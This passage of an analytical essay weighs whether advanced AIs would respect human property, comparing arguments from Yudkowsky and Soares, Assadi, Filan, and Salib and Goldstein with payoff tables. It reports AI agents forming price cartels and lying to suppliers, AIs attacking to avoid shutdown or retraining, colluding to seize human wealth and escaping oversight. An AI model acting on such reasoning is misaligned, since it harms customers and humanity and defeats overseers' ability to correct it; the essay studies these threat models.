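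The experimenters then continued each of the three markets for ten more periods under three conditions. When both agents stayed, prices remained in that range in all 30 periods. When a fresh copy replaced one agent, prices were in that range in 9 of 30 periods, and when fresh copies replaced both, in 1 of 30. The newcomers started with prices above the monopoly level, so the customers did not benefit.

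Three markets are a small sample, but the agents evidently depended on their shared history, since replacing one of them with a copy of the same model was much like bringing in a stranger.

A Maghribi trader who cheated an Italian could lose business if other Maghribis heard about it and minded. If copies of an AI agent share a goal, and cheating outsiders serves it, they can all hear about the cheating without any of them having a reason to stop cooperating with the cheater. Outsiders are safe only if the goal rules out cheating them or if someone outside the group can punish all the copies.

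When one copy of an AI model cheats a customer, the customer learns something about every other copy. The rabbis made a similar argument about disgrace, that gentiles might judge all Jews by one thief. If the customer and his friends stop using the model, its developer loses business and has a reason to correct it. The developer can correct a model more thoroughly than any guild could discipline its members, because retraining changes every later copy at once. Opus 5 joined cartels in all its arena games, while its successor joined none but still lied to suppliers.

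## Would advanced AIs that honor deals with each other honor deals with humans?

Suppose AIs became so capable that their developers could no longer retrain or control them, and they kept their bargains with each other because each needed the others' trust. Some writers on AI risk expect that these AIs would still take what humans own, while others think that the need for trust among AIs would protect humans too.

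### The farmer and the hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would wipe out humanity. One objection they answer in an online supplement is that other AIs would see an AI that stole from humans as a thief and refuse to deal with it.

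*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the supplement, replies that someone who sees a farmer take eggs from his hen does not conclude that he is a thief. AIs could likewise respect each other's property but not humans' property, and none of them would see a contradiction. Two AIs that agree to leave each other's property alone have no reason to also agree that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could not resist them much.

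The comparison explains how a double standard could work, but not why AIs would adopt one. The farmer's neighbors don't object when he takes his own hens' eggs because they already regard hens as property. They would object if he took eggs from another farmer's henhouse. The dispute is about whether AIs would class humans with the hens or with the farmers. In Greif's model of the Maghribi traders, a rule that protected only members could sustain itself, but so could a rule that protected outsiders.

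Yudkowsky and Soares think a rule that protected humans would not last. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. They expect the city's humans would end up with nearly all the power, though nobody could say in advance when or how.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that there would be a community of AIs. One AI might get far enough ahead to control everything, or several might build a single successor to pursue their combined goals. They count any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as a single AI, so a million copies with the same goal are one AI. They think it is hard to predict whether one AI or many would emerge. If there is only one, no other AI can punish it for taking human property.

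### Promises that humans cannot check

An AI might still keep its promises to humans because it cared about keeping promises. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is unlikely because human honor is a product of evolution. Natural selection had trouble finding genes that would make people keep promises only when their long-term reputation was at stake, so people evolved a simpler dislike of lying and cheating. As a result, they sometimes keep a promise even when breaking it would do them no harm.

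Developers shape AIs by a different process, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process would produce the same shortcut. An AI could instead keep its promises only when doing so benefited it. They add that even among humans, keeping deals with strangers and foreigners is not universal across cultures.

This argument is weaker for AIs that learn from human writing, which is full of people who keep their word. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's weaker AIs may keep deals if developers train them to talk like honorable people, but they expect a much more intelligent system to lose the habit. They compare the change to growing up, since few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. Tests on current models cannot show whether the habit would last in such a system.

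Humans might instead make a deal with an AI while they can still shut it down, letting it grow more powerful in exchange for a promise to share what it gains. The AI may be sincere, but humans cannot tell whether its more powerful successor will keep the promise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the humans to a person considering a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Buying is worthwhile only if the car has more than an 80 percent chance of working. A clever salesman will be honest with mechanics, who can tell whether a car works, and sell the broken cars to everyone else.

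Other AIs may be like the mechanics. In 2014, researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute studied programs that could read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma once. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages.

That result is surprising, because each FairBot's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. According to Löb's theorem in logic, if you can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then you can prove the statement. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would make both of them cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

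A related program, PrudentBot, cooperates with FairBot but cheats some programs that would have cooperated whatever it did. This is a simple double standard, because PrudentBot cooperates only with partners that make their cooperation depend on its own. People who cannot read an AI's code cannot reliably make their cooperation depend on the AI's. Yudkowsky and Soares think two AIs could also build a third AI that both of them trusted, but that humans could not tell a trustworthy design from a trap.

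### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi of Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, thinks AIs would protect human property out of self-interest. He wants AIs with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts. He expects AIs eventually to do all the work and own most of the wealth, while humans live off their own investments.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks they refrain mainly because owners everywhere would fear being next and stop working and investing. He also cites Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized factories and crops between 1918 and 1921. He says in his interview with Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

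Neither example is close to the case of humans among AIs. Alaskans are insiders who live under the same constitution as everyone else. The Bolsheviks took property that people were using to produce things, during a civil war. Their failure does not show what happens when a government takes only the savings of people who no longer work.

Assadi answers that the AIs still working will stop being useful too. He imagines three grades of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. Suppose the C AIs seize human property on the ground that humans have become useless. The A AIs still have work, but they can see that better AIs will one day replace them. They will want to keep their savings when that happens, so they have reason to defend the savings of everyone who is already obsolete.

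This fear should deter an AI from seizing human wealth only if the expected loss, discounted to today, exceeds the gain. Suppose humans own 5 percent of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If AIs divide the human share in proportion to their wealth, an A AI with 100 gains about 5.3. Suppose it expects to become obsolete in 20 years and then lose everything. At a discount factor of 0.9 per year, that loss is worth about 12.2 today, so the AI should oppose the seizure. If it expects to become obsolete in 30 years instead, the loss is worth only 4.2 today, and it should join in.

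The AI must also believe that its own property would be seized in turn. If it expects to be obsolete in 20 years, it should oppose the seizure only if it puts that chance above about 43 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares would say the chance is far lower, because AIs could take human property under a rule that protects every AI.

Assadi doubts AIs would settle on such a double standard. Property is what game theorists call a focal point, an arrangement people stick to because each expects the others to. Many natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and he expects AIs to work alongside humans in mixed organizations long before humans become obsolete. He thinks denying AIs rights would make the line between humans and AIs much more important. In 1804, after slaves won Haiti's independence, its ruler ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

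He also thinks AIs will find it harder to trust each other than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so an AI may not prove much by showing another its code. If AIs build a trusted third party together, one of them might hide a back door in it that a weaker AI might be unable to find. If he is right, weaker AIs would be in much the same position toward the strongest ones as humans are.

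His argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows all the others. This could happen if AIs improved their own software faster and faster. In economic models, each improvement speeds up the next if software efficiency more than doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Assadi thinks recent data make this condition about as likely as not to hold, but that progress would slow if the supply of chips and outside data stayed fixed. He puts the chance of runaway improvement at 5 to 10 percent. He was also reassured that AIs at the time could win programming contests but struggled to book a flight, though AI agents have improved quickly since.

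### Filan's objections

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for his podcast AXRP, thinks AIs could easily tell useful parties from useless ones. They could keep trading with everyone who produces something, however little, and cut out the rest. Assadi replies that an A AI will itself someday be one of the parties that produce nothing.

Filan points out that this reply requires AI progress to continue, because the best possible AIs would never become obsolete. Assadi answers that even they might depend on others. Suppose the best AIs pay weaker ones 40 a year in wages, and human property yields 5 a year. If seizing that property frightens the weaker AIs into demanding raises of more than 12.5 percent, the best AIs lose more than they gain. The weaker AIs might even go on strike.

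Filan objects that the best AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi says that weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap models may always be better suited to simple jobs. Neither claims to know how hard it would be to protect the computers.

Assadi also asks why humans could not upgrade themselves, if AIs could avoid obsolescence by upgrading. Filan expects AIs to be much easier to upgrade, since engineers can design them for it and have records of how they trained them.

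Filan's best objection is that, by Assadi's reasoning, humans should spare pigs for fear that more powerful AIs will treat humans the same way, but humans go on eating pork. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about future AIs, while AIs will certainly know that better ones are coming. Filan replies that most people who work on AI risk, who do think about this, are not vegetarian. This is some evidence that fear of being treated the same way does little when the victims seem to belong to another category. The removal of the Cherokee is similar evidence, since it hardly troubled America's foreign lenders.

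Assadi adds that pigs do not take part in any system of mutual restraint, and that people cannot explain a bargain to an animal. If ants understood offers, humans could make useful deals even with them, such as having them clean pipes. Filan suspects that advanced AIs will have ways of cooperating that humans understand no better than ants understand contracts.

Assadi replies that Amazon uses corporate structures that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, but it does not take his property. This shows that a gap in sophistication need not lead to theft. But the ice cream seller is also protected by police and courts that are stronger than Amazon. Humans among advanced AIs would have the same protection only if other AIs enforced the law for them.

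Filan also worries that if one AI seized human property, others could follow, since they would have less reason to keep a rule that had already been broken. He supposes that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property even though it would be irrational. If 100 AIs act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 39 percent. With 500, it is about 92 percent. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning" but hopes that AIs would police each other, because a breach would threaten them all.

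Policing is essential to his argument, because a single thief bears little of the harm it causes. Suppose an AI that owns 1 percent of all wealth seizes the humans' 5 percent, and the resulting loss of confidence makes all other property worth 10 percent less. The other AIs together lose about 9.4 percent of the world's wealth, but the thief loses only 0.1 percent and gains 5 percent, so it will be deterred only if the others punish it.

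Filan also asks about smaller thefts, since conquerors often took part of what people owned and left them the rest. Assadi accepts that this can be rational, and says humans might someday get less than they were supposed to. AIs' fear of being robbed next probably protects humans better against losing everything than against losing a tenth. Assadi estimates the risk of extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

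### Peace through trade with humans

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, also want AIs to have private legal rights, but for a different reason. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib says their basic idea is that how AIs treat us will depend significantly on how we treat them. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly argues that rights would give AIs less reason to deceive people.

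In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model the relationship between humans and AIs as a two-player game. The law now treats an AI as its developer's property. A developer will want to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the developer's, and the AI will want to prevent this. Either side can attack, which for humans includes shutting the AIs down. The table gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

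| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000, though they could have had 3,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein first consider a law that protects AIs only from the worst treatment, such as deletion. Under it, humans could still force AIs to work for them.

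| | Humans force AIs to work | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500 and 3,500 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

The AIs now obey because they get 1,500 by obeying instead of 1,000, and humans get 3,500 by keeping them at work instead of 3,000. But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide when humans forced AIs to work. No division would satisfy both, because AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw a protection that costs them money.

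Contracts work better because both sides gain from them. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal. In the model, each side gains 3 from each deal, so after 1,667 deals each has more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
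| AIs trade | 0 and 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if the other trades and to attack if the other attacks. If trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, it should trade only if it thinks humans are more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17 percent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing AIs that humans intend to trade.

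They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just raise the number of deals needed, which is too optimistic. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, one deal a year is worth only 30 in total, however long it continues. Trade beats a prize of 5,000 only if it brings the AIs at least 500 a year, which takes about 167 deals, and continues to do so. An AI could profit from trade for decades, then attack when humans no longer had much to sell.

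Their argument therefore depends on humans remaining useful. They think comparative advantage could keep humans useful even if AIs became better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI short of computer chips might similarly pay humans to maintain its machines so that it could use the chips for something more valuable.

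Whether advanced AIs would honor deals with humans depends on which resources the AIs are short of. Humans don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. If AIs were short of energy, every human would be using energy the AIs wanted, and the AIs would do better to take it. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would not keep humans safe in that case.

The destruction a war would cause gives humans some further protection. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division. AIs certain to win would still get only 80 percent, so they might leave humans up to 20 percent, but humans would have little power to bargain for more.

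Assadi's argument does not depend on humans being useful or able to fight. He expects AIs to protect idle humans because failing to do so would frighten other AIs. In Salib and Goldstein's model, all the AIs are one player, so there are no other AIs to frighten. The only punishment for attacking humans is losing trade with them (bilateral punishment).

### How large the spillover would be

These arguments disagree about the sizes of the terms in one comparison. Leaving human property alone pays an AI if

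T + C + S > G

where G is what it would gain by seizing the property, T is the value today of its future trade with humans, and C is the expected cost of the fight. S is the spillover, the business with other AIs that it would lose. Salib and Goldstein rely on T and C. Assadi relies on S, while Yudkowsky and Soares think all three terms would be close to zero.

Suppose the property is worth 30 and the AI's future business with other AIs is worth 90. If humans can neither trade nor fight, the AI leaves them alone only if the chance of losing that business is above 0.33, close to the 0.32 threshold for the trader at the start. If trade with humans is worth 15 and a fight would cost 5, a chance of 0.11 is enough. Assadi's argument and Salib and Goldstein's therefore support each other, because when humans remain somewhat useful, a much smaller risk of losing business with other AIs is enough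 to protect them.

If an AI seized all human property, other AIs would certainly hear of it, but it is much less clear that they would mind. They might doubt the thief's honesty, but not if they could inspect its mind and see that it kept its word to AIs. They might also fear for their own property, but not if the thief could make a verifiable promise to leave it alone. The better AIs become at checking each other, the less an AI would harm its dealings with other AIs by cheating humans. If only the strongest AIs can check, the weaker ones have reason to worry about what happens to humans.

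The table lists what each argument has to assume.

| | How many AIs | How alike they are | Whether they see humans as parties to the same rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | One, or several that can cooperate without humans | Alike enough to verify each other or build a common successor | No; humans are like hens |
| Assadi | Many, none able to win alone | Unequal, so that most expect to become obsolete | Yes; all owners share one legal system, and a threat to one is a threat to all |
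| Salib and Goldstein | One is enough | Does not matter | Yes, as long as humans have something to sell or can make war costly |

Assadi's assumptions are the most demanding, because he needs many AIs with different interests. If the world ran on copies of two or three models, there might be only two or three such parties, and they could more easily agree to divide what humans own. But Yudkowsky and Soares's case against a world of many AIs also requires more than a large gap in intelligence. They have to assume that the AIs would honor deals with every other AI but not with humans, and that the weakest AIs would trust the others not to exclude them later.

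### Making AIs answer for one another

The law could give AIs a reason to care how other AIs treat humans, as collective liability gave medieval merchants a reason to care about their neighbors' debts. Salib and Goldstein point out that AIs with property would have something to lose. A court could fine them, or bar them from certain kinds of business as it might disbar a dishonest lawyer.

One proposal is to forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. AIs might also have to record how they use computing power. Courts would base fines on how much a violation helped the AI escape human control, because the violation might not have caused any damage yet.

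These penalties fall on the AI that broke the rule, but it may be hard to say which AI that is. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AIs, though they too think copies with identical goals might act as one.

If each copy were liable only for its own thefts, fines would be easy to avoid. Suppose a copy that owns 50 steals 1,000 for its group and passes the money on. A court that can collect only from the thief recovers 50. If 200 copies with 50 each were liable for one another's thefts, the court could recover everything, and the group would gain nothing. Copies that work for different owners are a harder case, because the fine would fall on people who had done nothing wrong, like the Pisan wool merchant who lost his goods over a stranger's debt.

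The law could also make developers pay for harm their AIs cause. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, has proposed strict liability, under which developers pay even if they were not careless, together with punitive damages. In his interview with Filan, Assadi supports punitive damages for companies that come close to causing an intelligence explosion. He also suggests that a developer could keep a share of its AI's earnings, which would give it a stake in the AI's reputation. But the more freedom AIs have, the less a developer can do to prevent the harm it pays for, since it can no longer retrain them at will.

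All these rules depend on a court that can enforce its judgments. Florence could hold Pisan goods because the goods were in Florence. Salib and Goldstein say that legal rights and duties would make no difference to an AI so powerful that it faced almost no risk from humans. Only other AIs could enforce a judgment against it, and they would do so only if they thought wronging humans was worth punishing.
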